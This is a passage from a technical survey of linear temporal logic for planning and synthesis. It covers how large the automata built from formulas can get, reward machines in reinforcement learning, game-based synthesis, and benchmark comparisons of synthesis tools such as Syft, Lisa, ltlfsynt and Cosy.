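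No deterministic Büchi automaton exists for F G a. Deterministic automata for LTL need a richer acceptance rule, such as the Rabin condition. This condition lists pairs of state sets and requires that, for at least one pair, a run visits the first set infinitely often and the second only finitely often. Shmuel Safra published a construction for such automata in 1988. Tabajara and Vardi (2021), in *Linear Temporal Logic*, call it notoriously hard to understand and implement. They also point out that minimising an automaton over infinite traces is NP-complete, whereas minimising a DFA with n states takes time proportional to n log n.

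Limit-deterministic Büchi automata allow nondeterministic choices at first, but a run must eventually jump into a deterministic part to be accepted, because only that part contains accepting transitions. For F G a, the jump is a guess that a will hold from now on. Sickert and colleagues show that these automata suffice to compute the maximum probability of satisfying a formula in a Markov decision process. For some classes of formulas they are exponentially smaller than deterministic Rabin automata, but their worst-case size is also doubly exponential.

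Newer translations mostly simplify the construction, since they cannot improve the worst case. *One Theorem to Rule Them All* (Esparza, Křetínský and Sickert, 2018) derives deterministic, limit-deterministic and nondeterministic automata from one decomposition of formulas, all of the best possible size up to constants in the exponents. *New Translations From LTL with Past to LDBA and DPA* (2026) extends the rewriting approach to formulas that also refer to the past. *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* first converts the formula to a normal form, which can be exponentially longer, and then uses ordinary DFAs for its parts. Software can minimise each DFA, but the whole translation is still doubly exponential in the worst case.

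### From an automaton back to a formula

A learned automaton can be translated into a formula only if it is counter-free, and much less is known about the size of the result. Boker, Lehtinen and Sickert (2022), in *On the Translation of Automata to Linear Temporal Logic*, gave the first general upper bound for infinite traces with a fixed number of exponentials. Their formulas can be triply exponential in length. For finite traces, they credit Thomas Wilke with a doubly exponential translation. These are upper bounds, so much shorter formulas may exist.

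For traces that repeat a single symbol, only the length matters, and exact answers are known. If an n-state DFA has an equivalent formula, it has one whose size is proportional to n. An n-state NFA can require a formula whose size is quadratic in n. For example, an NFA with a 10-step loop and an 11-step loop that share one state has 20 states and accepts every length that is a sum of tens and elevens. The largest length it rejects is 89. The nesting argument that ruled out a formula for parity also shows that any formula for this task must nest its temporal operators at least 89 deep.

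The automaton can also be the shorter description, as it was for the ten-stage task under the lenient reading.

### How often the worst case occurs

Tabajara and Vardi argue that the doubly exponential bound is a poor guide to practice, because the worst case is rare and the bound mainly reflects how concise LTL is.

The second part of this argument is easiest to see in a variant of the badge task. Suppose that customers request parcels, which differ in five yes-or-no features such as "large" and "fragile", and the robot must finally deliver a parcel that matches some earlier request. A formula can compare the features one by one:

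F(request ∧ N₁ ∧ … ∧ N₅), where Nᵢ = (pᵢ ∧ F(deliver ∧ pᵢ)) ∨ (¬pᵢ ∧ F(deliver ∧ ¬pᵢ))

The formula has 82 symbols, and its DFA has at least 2^32 states, one for each set of parcel types that customers may have requested. If each of the 32 types instead has its own pair of propositions, "type k requested" and "type k delivered", the formula becomes a list of 32 alternatives, F(requestₖ ∧ F deliverₖ). This longer formula describes the same task for traces with one delivery, and its DFA still has at least 2^32 states. That is only singly exponential in the length of the longer formula, so one of the two exponentials in the original came from its formula being shorter.

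This changes how the blow-up should be described, but not the DFA's size. Every DFA for the task has to distinguish those sets, whether or not it came from a formula. A program that only monitors one run can store the current set in 32 bits, but the number of states becomes a problem when an algorithm has to list or search them all.

The claim that large DFAs are rare depends on experiments. In the best-known one, *Optimized Temporal Monitors for SystemC* (Tabakov, Rozier and Vardi, 2012) generated monitors for 1,200 random formulas and 127 formulas from scalable patterns. The minimised DFA was usually smaller than the NFA it was built from, sometimes by three orders of magnitude.

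The DFAs in that result can be smaller than the NFAs because only the DFAs were minimised. Every DFA is also an NFA, so the smallest NFA is never larger than the smallest DFA. The comparison shows that the NFA construction produces many unnecessary states, which determinising and minimising can remove. It doesn't measure the gap between the best NFA and the best DFA.

The automata also only detected bad prefixes, which is easier than what a task automaton must do. Four of the twelve pattern families, such as "each pᵢ holds infinitely often", have no bad prefixes, so a single state is enough for any n. The 127 pattern formulas also leave out the hardest cases, because they include only formulas for which at least one version of the software finished.

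Experiments with complete LTLf formulas support the same conclusion. *LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (2020) compared minimal DFAs with constructed NFAs on three families of benchmarks. The two had the same number of states in one family, and the NFA was slightly larger in the other two.

*On the Power of Automata Minimization in Reactive Synthesis* (Zhu, Tabajara and colleagues, 2020) makes a more telling comparison, between minimal DFAs for a formula and for the same traces read backwards. The badge task is easier backwards because the DFA reads the final number first and only has to store that one. For every LTLf formula, the backward DFA is at most singly exponential in size, which also makes logics about the past attractive. The paper found that the backward DFAs were often similar in size to the forward ones or even larger, whereas the forward ones should have been much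 larger if double blow-ups were common.

*Hybrid Compositional Reasoning for Reactive Synthesis from Finite-Horizon Specifications* (Bansal, Li and colleagues, 2019) points out that even a singly exponential DFA can be too big. It also says that minimal DFAs of realistic specifications are rarely more than exponential, but it cites the experiment on monitors for this, so it is not separate evidence. *Symbolic LTLf Synthesis* (2017) tested long conjunctions by generating 4,500 formulas, each made by joining randomly chosen copies of 20 small ones. When the translation did not finish within 120 seconds, more time didn't help, because it ran out of memory.

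Translators have since become better at avoiding unnecessary states. The widely used tool MONA builds small DFAs for the parts of a formula and minimises the result each time it combines them. *Compositional Approach to Translate LTLf/LDLf into Deterministic Finite Automata* (De Giacomo and Favorito, 2021) extends this approach to LDLf. The approach has an even worse theoretical worst case than the standard translation, but it performs competitively because minimisation keeps the intermediate automata small.

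In *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026), only 30 of 1,145 instances from a synthesis competition hit the 300-second time limit while software was building the individual DFAs. Every instance in the set was a conjunction that the method could split into parts, so the result is little evidence of how hard it is to build DFAs for whole specifications. People also choose competition problems partly because existing tools have some chance of solving them.

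### Which learned tasks are at risk

Tasks that join small templates with "and" cannot have a doubly exponential DFA, because each "and" at most multiplies the numbers of states. Shah and colleagues' bans, sub-goals and orderings need at most three states each, so a conjunction of k of them needs at most 3^k. Most robotic missions in the catalogues are also conjunctions of small templates. The number of states can still grow exponentially with the number of templates, as it does with ten response rules.

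Alur and La Torre, in *Deterministic Generators and Games for Ltl Fragments*, show which operators make the double blow-up possible for infinite traces. Formulas built with F and "and" have deterministic automata of at most exponential size, even if one negates such formulas or joins them with "or" at the outermost level. Adding X keeps the size exponential. Allowing "or" inside the temporal operators makes the size doubly exponential, with or without X, and so does nesting F and G freely.

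In the badge and parcel formulas, the "or" inside each comparison lets a digit or feature take either value, so n comparisons cover 2^n different items. Without the "or", a formula of the same length could describe only one item. An inner "or" does not always require a large automaton, however. For example, "Visit a or b, then c" is F((a ∨ b) ∧ XF c), and its DFA has three states.

A task risks needing a huge automaton when it compares a later event, feature by feature, with any number of earlier ones, as in "Return a tool to any place where you have seen one of the same size, colour and owner". Exact delays carry a milder risk. The rule that b must hold exactly ten steps after every a needs 1,025 states, because the DFA has to store which of the last ten steps contained an a. If b may instead hold at any of the ten steps after an a, only the oldest unanswered a matters, and 12 states are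 enough.

Whether a learner would return a formula from the bad family depends on the method. Even with only three features, the parcel formula has 50 symbols, far more than Roy and Huang's enumeration could handle. A language model has no such limit and could produce the formula from one sentence about matching orders.

State merging cannot return a four-billion-state DFA either, because it never produces more states than the tree of demonstrations it starts from. For the parcel task with five features, it would have to treat some different sets of requests as the same, so the automaton would accept some wrong deliveries or reject some correct ones.

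## What automaton size costs in planning

A large task automaton is a problem when a program must search it together with the environment. Their product has one state for every pair (s, q) of an environment state s and an automaton state q. An action that takes the environment from s to s′ takes the pair to (s′, δ(q, L(s′))), so the automaton reads each place's label when the robot arrives there. The table gives the sizes for a 100 × 100 grid. The rows for chains use the lenient reading, which needs no failed state.

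| Task | Automaton states | Product states |
|---|---|---|
| running example | 6 | 60,000 |
| ten sub-goals in one chain | 11 | 110,000 |
| ten sub-goals in two chains of five | 36 | 360,000 |
| ten unordered sub-goals | 1,024 | 10,240,000 |
| twenty unordered sub-goals | 1,048,576 | 10,485,760,000 |

A learner that stores one 8-byte number for each of four moves in every product state needs about 330 megabytes of memory for ten unordered sub-goals and about 336 gigabytes for twenty.

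The product turns the task into an ordinary reachability problem, where the goal is any pair whose automaton state is accepting. In a deterministic world, breadth-first search of the product finds a shortest plan.

One can also give the agent a reward of 1 for reaching an accepting pair and use reinforcement learning, but discounting can change which policy is best. Suppose one route completes the task in 5 steps with probability 0.8, and another always completes it in 15 steps. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the first route is worth 0.8 × 0.9^5 ≈ 0.47 and the second 0.9^15 ≈ 0.21, so the agent learns the less reliable route. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 proof by Alur and colleagues that no translation into discounted rewards avoids this problem in every unknown environment.

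The ten billion states in the last row also exaggerate the difficulty of that task. If the robot can walk freely between the twenty places, it can visit them in any order, so finding some plan takes no search. Only the shortest plan is hard to find, because finding it is a version of the travelling salesman problem. Even then, the planner can first compute the distances between the places and then track only which places the robot has visited and which one it visited last. This leaves 20 × 2^19 combinations, or about 10.5 million, a thousandth of the full product. The number still roughly doubles with each new sub-goal, but it no longer depends on the size of the grid.

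### Reward machines in reinforcement learning

Toro Icarte and colleagues used an ordinary learning algorithm on the product as their baseline. This algorithm learns separately for each state of the reward machine. If the robot in the running example walks to c in the state start, it learns only that this move fails in that state.

Their main improvement, counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM), makes use of the program's access to the machine. After each move, the program computes what would have happened in each of the other machine states. So the robot also learns from its failed walk to c that the same move would have completed the task from the state "both". These extra experiences are accurate because the robot's movement through the building doesn't depend on the machine state. CRM still converges to an optimal policy when the values are stored in a table.

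A second method, hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines (HRM), learns one small policy for each arrow of the machine and another policy that chooses among the arrows. It often learns faster at first but can end up with a worse policy overall. For example, an agent bringing coffee to an office learns to go to the nearest coffee machine, even if another one is closer to the office.

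CRM and HRM both beat the baseline in every experiment, and CRM found the best policies in all but one. The experiments used two grid worlds, a box of moving coloured balls, and a simulated running robot. The difference was greatest when the robot had to run back and forth between two points. It averaged nine laps per episode with CRM and about six with HRM. The baseline was still no better than random after 30 million steps, which took more than three days of computing.

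These methods need fewer samples but more computation per sample, and the extra computation grows with the automaton. In the tabular version, CRM makes one update per machine state at every step, and HRM makes one per transition. Ten unordered sub-goals would require about a thousand updates per step with CRM and about five thousand with HRM. The largest task in the experiments, three independent pairs of coloured balls, each to be touched in order, needs only 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 states, so the results don't show how well the methods work when the automaton is large.

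The experiments date from 2020 and the algorithms used for comparison are now old, but the product is still standard. Parac and colleagues use it in their work on noisy sensors, and Shao combines it with a related counterfactual technique for LTL tasks. Shao also describes earlier LTL methods with optimality guarantees as highly sample-inefficient. Krug and Neider consider reward machines established but hard to apply widely, because their labelling functions are written by hand.

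Researchers have also moved towards agents that can follow specifications they have not seen in training. Guo, İşik and colleagues (2026) note that most existing methods still learn a policy for one fixed specification. In *SpecRLBench*, a benchmark for agents that generalise, they compared five methods designed to do so and found that the methods had more difficulty as the specifications and environments became more complex.

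### Synthesis as a game

De Giacomo and Vardi solve synthesis as a game on the task automaton. In each round, the agent chooses a setting Y of its own propositions and the environment chooses a setting X of the others. For any set E of states, they define

Pre(E) = {s : there is a Y such that, for every X, δ(s, (X, Y)) is in E}

These are the states from which the agent can force the game into E in one step. The winning states come from a backward computation:

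- Win₀ is the set of accepting states.
- Winᵢ₊₁ is Winᵢ together with Pre(Winᵢ).

Winᵢ contains the states from which the agent can force success within i steps. In the example where a colleague may or may not deliver the parcel b, the state *both* joins in the first round and the state *got-b* joins in the second. The computation also provides the strategy, which is to make any choice that guarantees a state in Winᵢ when the current state joined in round i + 1. Each such choice brings the agent at least one step closer to success.

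Each round except the last adds at least one state, so there are at most about as many rounds as states. With suitable bookkeeping, the whole computation takes time linear in the number of states if the number of possible inputs is fixed. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* still describes games on the DFA as the classic approach.

Whether the agent can win sometimes depends on who moves first. De Giacomo and Vardi's definition of a strategy lets the agent see the environment's current move before choosing its own, but their algorithm requires the agent to move first. If the task is to show the same side of a coin as the environment, the agent wins under the definition and loses under the algorithm. Later papers specify the order. The agent moves first in *A Compositional Framework for On-the-Fly LTLf Synthesis* (2025), and the environment moves first in *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (Aminof,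 De Giacomo and colleagues, 2018).

### Why synthesis takes doubly exponential time

De Giacomo and Vardi prove that LTLf synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete, meaning that it can be solved in doubly exponential time and every problem solvable in that time reduces to it. The upper bound holds because the DFA is at most doubly exponential in size and solving the game takes time linear in that size.

For the lower bound, they name the reduction without spelling it out. It starts from alternating Turing machines, which are model computers whose moves two players choose. The machine accepts if the first player can force it to. With exponentially large memory, such machines solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in doubly exponential time. In outline, the reduction works as follows:

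1. The agent has to write out the machine's whole memory after each of its moves, one cell at a time, and give each cell a numbered address in binary.
2. The agent chooses the first player's moves, and the environment chooses the second player's.
3. After the agent has written a cell, the environment may object to it.
4. The formula compares the disputed cell with the cells at the same and neighbouring addresses in the previous copy of the memory, and checks that the change follows the machine's rules.

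The memory has exponentially many cells, but each address has only n digits. The formula can compare two addresses digit by digit, as in the badge task, so it stays short. Because the agent cannot predict which cell the environment will object to, it has to simulate the machine correctly. The agent therefore has a winning strategy exactly when the machine accepts.

This result is stronger than the lower bound on DFA size, which leaves open whether a method could solve the problem without building the DFA. The reduction shows that every method takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. This doesn't depend on an unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP, because some problems solvable in doubly exponential time provably cannot be solved in singly exponential time.

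*Symbolic Synthesis for LTLf+ Obligations* (2026) gives doubly exponential time as the worst case for LTLf synthesis. Baier, Camacho and colleagues claimed a singly exponential bound in *Finite LTL Synthesis is EXPTIME-complete*, posted on 14 September 2016, but withdrew the paper on 17 November because of an error in the proof. Their claim had seemed consistent with known results for planning, which is EXPTIME-complete under full observability and 2EXPTIME-complete under partial observability. Restricting the logic can lower the worst case, and *Emerson-Lei and Manna-Pnueli Games for LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Synthesis* (2025) proves a singly exponential bound for a logic built from formulas about the past.

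### Which problems need determinism

Many uses of a specification are easier than synthesis. The table compares their worst cases as the formula grows. The exception is the row for conditional planning, where the goal is simple and the description of the environment grows.

| Problem | What the program uses | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| checking a recorded run | the formula itself | polynomial time |
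| monitoring a run as it happens | the current DFA state | exponential memory |
| planning in a deterministic world | an NFA | polynomial memory, exponential time |
| conditional planning for a simple goal | the environment and a small DFA | exponential time |
| planning with known probabilities | a DFA for LTLf | doubly exponential automaton |
| synthesis | a DFA | doubly exponential time |

A program can check a recorded run without an automaton by working backwards from the last step, computing the value of each subformula at each step. A monitor has to read the run forwards, but it stores only the current state, which takes 20 bits for twenty unordered sub-goals.

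A planner in a deterministic world can use an NFA because it can choose the NFA's transitions along with the robot's actions. Suppose the robot must be at a on the twentieth step from the end. The NFA has to guess whether the current a is the right one, and the planner chooses the guess that fits the rest of its plan. The product of the grid with the 21-state NFA has 210,000 states, while the product with the smallest DFA has over ten billion. The planner can also build the NFA as it searches, which De Giacomo and Vardi use to test in polynomial memory whether a formula has any satisfying trace. An NFA doesn't help with unordered sub-goals, because there it is no smaller than the DFA.

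An NFA's guesses become a problem when the environment's behaviour is uncertain. For example, the formula X b ∨ X ¬b is true of every trace with at least two steps, but an NFA for it could guess at the first step whether the parcel b will arrive at the second. An opponent can always do the opposite of the guess, so an agent that plays the game on this NFA loses, even though the formula holds whatever the opponent does. If the parcel instead arrives with probability one half, the product gives a success probability of 50%, while the true probability is 100%. A DFA branches only after the parcel has or hasn't arrived, so it gives the right answer in both cases.

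Infinite traces add a difficulty, since there may be no step at which the task is finished. For probabilistic environments, Palasamudram and colleagues describe a standard two-stage solution. A program first finds the product states from which the agent can satisfy the specification with probability 1, which depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are. The program then maximises the probability of reaching one of those states. Limit-deterministic automata are enough for this method, even though they involve an initial guess. Rabin automata suit a learner that builds a model of the environment, but *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) cites a proof that they are unsuitable for learning without a model.

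In conditional planning with full observability, the environment can react unpredictably, but planning avoids the second exponential if the goal is just to reach some situation. An environment described by n true-or-false facts has up to 2^n states. Whether a step is legal depends only on the facts before and after it, so the environment's automaton is already deterministic. The automaton for the goal F φ, where φ is a condition on the current facts, needs only two states.

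The second exponential returns with more complicated goals. Aminof and colleagues show that planning for LTL goals is EXPTIME-complete in the size of the environment's description when the goal is fixed, and 2EXPTIME-complete in the size of the goal when the environment is fixed. They prove the second result using an environment in which anything can happen at any step, which makes planning the same problem as synthesis.

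### Keeping the environment out of the formula

Translating a specification into an automaton can take a lot of computation, so it matters whether a method translates the goal or the environment's description, which is usually much longer. *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* (De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu, 2023) compares two methods on a task where a robot arm has to place blocks at given locations. A person may move the blocks after each of the robot's actions and can always undo its work, so no strategy guarantees success.

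Their program, BeSyftP, therefore looks for a best-effort strategy, meaning one that no other strategy can match in every case where it succeeds while also succeeding in at least one more. In the parcel example, a best-effort robot could go to a, wait for its colleague, and go to c if the parcel arrives. A robot that went straight to c would fail even with a helpful colleague. BeSyftP follows a guaranteed strategy wherever one exists, and otherwise a plan that works if the environment cooperates. If success is no longer possible, it takes any legal action.

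An earlier method writes the environment into the formula and translates the whole formula into an automaton. With one block and a 20-minute limit on a laptop, it solved the task for up to 6 locations. BeSyftP, which translates only the goal and combines it with the environment afterwards, solved it for up to 1,000, the largest number tested. With three blocks, the earlier method timed out immediately.

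This is strong evidence for keeping the environment separate, but it doesn't show that the task needs an enormous automaton. One block, six locations and a robot arm probably allow only a few dozen arrangements, and an automaton for the environment needs little more than one state for each. The earlier method probably failed because recovering those arrangements from a long formula took too much work. BeSyftP also stores the environment in a compressed form, which may account for part of the difference.

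With six blocks, BeSyftP could handle only 10 locations. De Giacomo and colleagues explain that adding locations enlarges only the environment, while adding blocks also lengthens the goal formula, and computation can grow doubly exponentially with the formula's length.

### Limits that remain with a small automaton

Automaton size limits synthesis and any method that lists the product's states. But a task with a small automaton can still be hard, for at least four reasons.

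The difficulty of planning also depends on the number of possible inputs. Twenty propositions give 2^20 inputs, so a full transition table for even a six-state automaton has over six million entries. Programs can shorten the table by labelling transitions with conditions such as "a and not h", but they still have to find truth values for the agent's propositions that work whatever values the environment's propositions take. This problem can arise even in a task decided at the first step, whose automaton has only three states (undecided, fulfilled and failed). Finding the right values is still at least as hard as any NP-complete problem.

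The environment can also be too large on its own. A building with 30 doors that may each be open or closed has over a billion states, before counting the robot's position. The task automaton in the running example multiplies this number by only six, so a smaller one would hardly help.

In reinforcement learning, the reward may be too rare for the agent to find. The baseline that learned nothing in 30 million steps had a task that needs only two machine states. A task with a larger automaton can even be easier. Suppose that a robot wanders until it has visited ten places, and every order of first visits is equally likely. If the task is to visit all ten in any order, the automaton has 1,024 states and the robot always succeeds. If the order is fixed and any mistake is final, 12 states are enough, but the robot succeeds on average once in 3,628,800 attempts.

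The automaton can help here by showing the agent's progress. Toro Icarte and colleagues had the running robot pass five points in order, with a large reward only at the last. HRM gives a bonus for each completed stage, and its agent reached the end in under 90 steps. CRM has no such bonus and was unreliable on this task. Toro Icarte and colleagues also computed extra rewards automatically from the machine, which helped CRM and the baseline in the grid worlds but not in the continuous environments.

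The fourth limit is that some tasks cannot be learned reliably in an unknown environment, however small their automaton. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) gives an example that amounts to a choice between two levers. With each pull, one lever takes the agent to the goal with probability p, and the other takes it to a trap with probability p. Otherwise nothing happens. The agent can only guess which lever is which until one of them has an effect.

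The task "eventually reach the goal" has a two-state automaton. To learn it with at most a 10% chance of failure, the agent needs at least ln 0.2 / ln(1 − p) samples, which is about 1,600 if p is one in a thousand and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since the agent doesn't know p, no number of samples fixed in advance is enough. "Never enter the trap" has the same problem. Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL task is reliably learnable in every environment if and only if there is a fixed number of steps after which one can always tell whether a run fulfils it.

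A step limit makes the task learnable, but switching to finite traces doesn't if a run can still be arbitrarily long. The limit works partly by making the wrong choice of lever matter less. With p at one in a thousand and a limit of 100 steps, the right lever reaches the goal in only 9.5% of runs. If the guarantee allows policies up to 10 percentage points below the best, either lever is acceptable, and the agent doesn't have to tell them apart.

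Without a step limit, the agent must either have extra knowledge, such as the smallest probability of any possible transition, or accept a weaker guarantee. Palasamudram and colleagues offer such a weaker guarantee for reachability tasks. In stage k, their algorithm assumes that every possible transition has a probability of at least 1/2^k, and it sets its tolerance and permitted chance of failure to 1/2^k. For the levers with p = 1/1000, the assumption is correct from stage 10 onwards. The permitted chances of failure have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail. Since the tolerance also eventually falls below the gap between the best policies and the rest, the algorithm returns only optimal policies from some stage on. However, the agent cannot tell when it has reached that stage.

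## Planning without building the whole automaton

No method can avoid the doubly exponential worst case of synthesis. Many specifications are far from that worst case, though, and a planner can exploit this by storing the automaton compactly, building it in parts, or building only the states it needs. It can also reduce computation by handling a narrower range of tasks or providing a weaker guarantee.

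### Storing states as Boolean formulas

A program can describe a DFA without listing its states. For twenty unordered sub-goals, let the bit dᵢ record whether sub-goal pᵢ is done. At each step dᵢ becomes dᵢ ∨ pᵢ, and the automaton accepts when all twenty bits are true. Twenty update rules and one acceptance condition replace a list of 1,048,576 states. In general, m states need log₂ m bits, rounded up, so three bits are enough for the running example.

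A program can also solve the game on formulas. Syft, the tool that *Symbolic LTLf Synthesis* introduced in 2017, runs the usual backward computation but stores the winning states found so far as one formula, w, and the good moves from them as another.

Syft stores these formulas as binary decision diagrams (BDDs). A BDD tests one bit at a time, like a flow chart, and merges identical parts. Suppose the agent can complete one of the twenty sub-goals per round. After ten rounds, w is true of every state with at least ten sub-goals done. There are 616,666 such states, but the BDD has only 110 tests because only the number of completed sub-goals matters. Other sets lack this regularity, and for some functions the BDD is exponentially large whatever order the bits are tested in.

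In tests on conjunctions of five small formulas, a version of Syft that listed every state began to fail often at about 30 propositions, while the symbolic version could handle more than 40. Above 50, both usually failed because they could not build the DFA. Syft relied on MONA to build it, and MONA uses decision diagrams for the transitions but lists the states one by one, so Syft could compress the DFA only after MONA had built it in full. When MONA could build the DFA, Syft solved almost every game.

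### Building the parts first

Compositional methods build a small DFA for each part of a formula, combine them, and minimise the results along the way. The six parts of the running formula have 144 combinations of states. A program that combines them in a convenient order never has to look at more than 12:

| Combine | Pairs of states | After minimising |
|---|---|---|
| F a with ¬c U a | 6 | 3 |
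| F b with ¬c U b | 6 | 3 |
| the two results | 9 | 5 |
| that with F c | 10 | 6 |
| that with G ¬h | 12 | 6 |

The order in which automata are combined affects the size of the product. Bansal and colleagues always combine the two smallest automata, a sensible rule when nothing else is known. Here it can lead to a product of 45 pairs, because it may join F a, F b, F c and G ¬h before it uses the ordering constraints that make most of their combinations impossible.

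The tool Lisa lists the states of each automaton and minimises it while the automata are small. Once both automata it is about to combine have more than 800 states, or their product could exceed a second limit, Lisa switches to a symbolic encoding, which represents states as bits, and stops minimising. Minimisation usually made an automaton two or three times smaller, which saves a lot of memory in a list but only one or two bits in a symbolic encoding.

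With an hour and 8 gigabytes of memory for each formula, Lisa built 372 of 454 DFAs. The MONA-based method built 307, and a version of Lisa that always listed the states built 338. Lisa's advantage was clearest among DFAs known to need at least 250,000 states, of which it built 12 and the MONA-based method built one. But a person has to choose the switching limits. Bansal and colleagues set the second limit at 2,500 for most formulas and at 300,000 for one family of games.

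Lisa also ran into a bottleneck that hadn't been apparent with smaller automata. In some games about binary counters, the number of rounds needed to find all the winning states grows exponentially with the number of bits, and Lisa could spend more than 90% of its time on those rounds. A compact description of the states doesn't help, because each round depends on the one before.

De Giacomo and Favorito split the formula at every operator, not only at the outermost "and". Their tool, Lydia, built the DFA for one game of Nim in 9 seconds, while Lisa took 110. But Lydia ran out of memory on the largest counter games, where Lisa succeeded. Lydia works through LDLf, the logic with regular expressions, and each nested "repeat any number of times" can add another exponential to the worst case. The final DFA, once minimised, is still at most doubly exponential in size, so any growth beyond that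 happens in the intermediate automata.

Composition can't make the final DFA smaller than the task requires. Ten response rules still need 1,024 states, whichever order the program combines them in.

### Building only the states a search reaches

On-the-fly methods start at the initial state and solve the game while they build the automaton. They stop as soon as they know who wins from the initial state. Take the task "fetch coffee, or complete twenty sub-goals in any order":

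F coffee ∨ (F p₁ ∧ … ∧ F p₂₀)

The smallest DFA has 1,048,576 states. If the agent can fetch coffee in one move, a search that tries that move first needs only two of these states. But the search may have to consider every set of completed sub-goals if the agent can't get coffee.

*Engineering an LTLf Synthesis Tool* (Duret-Lutz, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes how ltlfsynt does this. The tool rewrites formulas as in the standard translation, but it handles all 2^n inputs at once by producing a decision diagram that tests one proposition at a time and ends in the possible next formulas.

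The tool treats each test in the diagram as a position in the game, where either the agent or the environment chooses the value of one proposition. Each position keeps a count of the successors whose winner is still unknown. When the tool determines which player wins at a position, it updates the positions that lead there, so it never searches the same part twice. It also checks whether the agent could succeed if the trace ended at the next step, and whether the agent has already lost.

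Duret-Lutz and colleagues ran the tool on 1,397 specifications from SYNTCOMP, the annual competition for synthesis tools, with limits of 15 minutes and 4 gigabytes. The programs only had to decide whether a strategy exists. Nike, Lisa and LydiaSyft were the top three in the competition's LTLf track in 2023 and 2024.

| Program | Method | Decided, of 1,397 | Games decided, of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
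| ltlfsynt, best setting | on the fly | 1,374 | 99 |
| ltlfsynt, whole DFA first | complete DFA | 1,360 | 85 |
| Nike | on the fly | 1,236 | 20 |
| Lisa | compositional | 1,208 | 34 |
| LydiaSyft | compositional | 1,139 | 36 |
| Cynthia | on the fly | 511 | 40 |

Searching on the fly accounts for little of this lead. Without the one-step checks, the on-the-fly version decided 1,364 specifications, only four more than the version that built every DFA first. The decision diagrams and the preparation of the formulas mattered more. Before it starts, ltlfsynt splits a specification into parts that don't share any of the agent's propositions, then solves each part separately. With this preparation turned off, its lead over Nike fell from 138 specifications to 51. Splitting helps on this test set because 1,237 of the specifications are random conjunctions whose parts are often unrelated.

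The games are harder to split, and the search itself made more difference for them. For a game with two eight-bit counters, building the whole DFA first took 241 seconds, searching on the fly took 33 seconds, and adding the one-step checks reduced the time to 0.05 seconds.

### Combining the two approaches

Cosy, the tool in *A Compositional Framework for On-the-Fly LTLf Synthesis*, solves a separate game for each part of a conjunction. If any part has no winning strategy, the whole conjunction has none. In the version of the running example where a colleague may or may not deliver the parcel b, F b has no winning strategy, so Cosy can stop without checking a, c or h.

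Even if every part has a strategy, Cosy still has to combine them. Suppose one part requires the robot to finish at a and another requires it to finish at b. A robot that goes to a and then to b achieves each at some moment, but never both at once. Cosy therefore keeps, for each part, all the states from which the agent can still win, and merges the rest into a single losing state. It then searches the next part using only moves that don't lose the parts it has already combined. A proof in the paper assumes that a strategy that wins every part also wins the conjunction. The example above is a counterexample, but the algorithm avoids the problem because it solves the combined game again.

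Cosy solved 3,149 of 3,380 specifications within 30 minutes each, compared with 3,000 for Nike, 2,835 for LydiaSyft and 2,169 for Lisa. Much of the gain came from specifications that no strategy can fulfil. Of the 1,590 conjunctions Cosy solved, it stopped on 1,031 because a single part was impossible. On random and pattern formulas that do have a strategy, Cosy solved 388 conjunctions and Nike solved 391. Neither paper compares Cosy with ltlfsynt, and the two sets of tests used different computers and limits, so it is unclear which is faster.

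The newer *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* extends these methods to conjunctions that no strategy can guarantee in full, and looks for strategies that secure as much of their value as possible. Its four variants solved between 1,005 and 1,060 of 1,145 such competition specifications within 300 seconds. *On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* extends ltlfsynt to agents that can't see some of the propositions. If the robot can't tell whether the parcel has arrived, it has to track every state the automaton might be in. Older methods first build an automaton for these sets of states, while the extended tool builds the sets as needed.

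### Guesses that a program can check

For infinite traces, a tool called Strix dominated the competition's tracks for deciding whether a strategy exists, until SemML won them. *SemML* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2025) describes the newer tool, which also solves a game on automata but uses machine learning to choose which part of the game to explore next. A bad prediction can slow the tool down, but it can't make the answer wrong, because the tool still has to find a winning strategy.

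Language models can play a larger part, again provided that their output is checked. In 2026, Schmitt et al. had large reasoning models write hardware circuits from temporal logic specifications, and used verification tools to check the circuits and return feedback. A circuit that passes the check provably meets its specification. But a model's repeated failure doesn't prove that no such circuit exists, whereas a synthesis algorithm with enough time and memory always determines whether one exists.

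### Writing the task about the past

Pure-past temporal logic replaces operators about the future with operators about what has already happened. A finite trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at the last step. O φ ("once") means that φ has held at some step so far, H φ ("historically") that it has held at every step so far, and Y φ ("yesterday") that it held at the previous step. The running example in both forms is:

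- future: F a ∧ F b ∧ F c ∧ (¬c U a) ∧ (¬c U b) ∧ G ¬h
- past: O c ∧ H(c → (O a ∧ O b)) ∧ H ¬h

The past version requires that c has happened, that a and b had happened whenever c did, and that h never has. It needs one bit for each temporal operator, and a program can write down the update rules directly from the formula:

| Part of the formula | Bit at the start | New value at each step |
|---|---|---|
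| O a | A = 0 | A or a |
| O b | B = 0 | B or b |
| O c | C = 0 | C or c |
| H(c → (O a ∧ O b)) | V = 1 | V, and either no c or both new A and new B |
| H ¬h | S = 1 | S and no h |

The trace satisfies the formula if C, V and S are all 1 at the end. On the trace a, c, b, c, V becomes 0 at the second step because B is still 0, and V can never return to 1.

A past formula with k temporal operators needs k bits, plus at most one more for the verdict, so its DFA has at most 2^(k+1) states. Building the symbolic form takes time linear in the length of the formula. The construction is deterministic because the trace so far determines whether each part of the formula is true. LydiaSyft+, a program described in *Emerson-Lei and Manna-Pnueli Games for LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Synthesis*, builds symbolic DFAs for past formulas directly, but for LTLf formulas it has to call a translator that lists the states.

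Pure-past logic can express the same tasks as LTLf, and the common templates barely grow:

| Template | About the future | About the past |
|---|---|---|
| ban | G ¬h | H ¬h |
| sub-goal | F a | O a |
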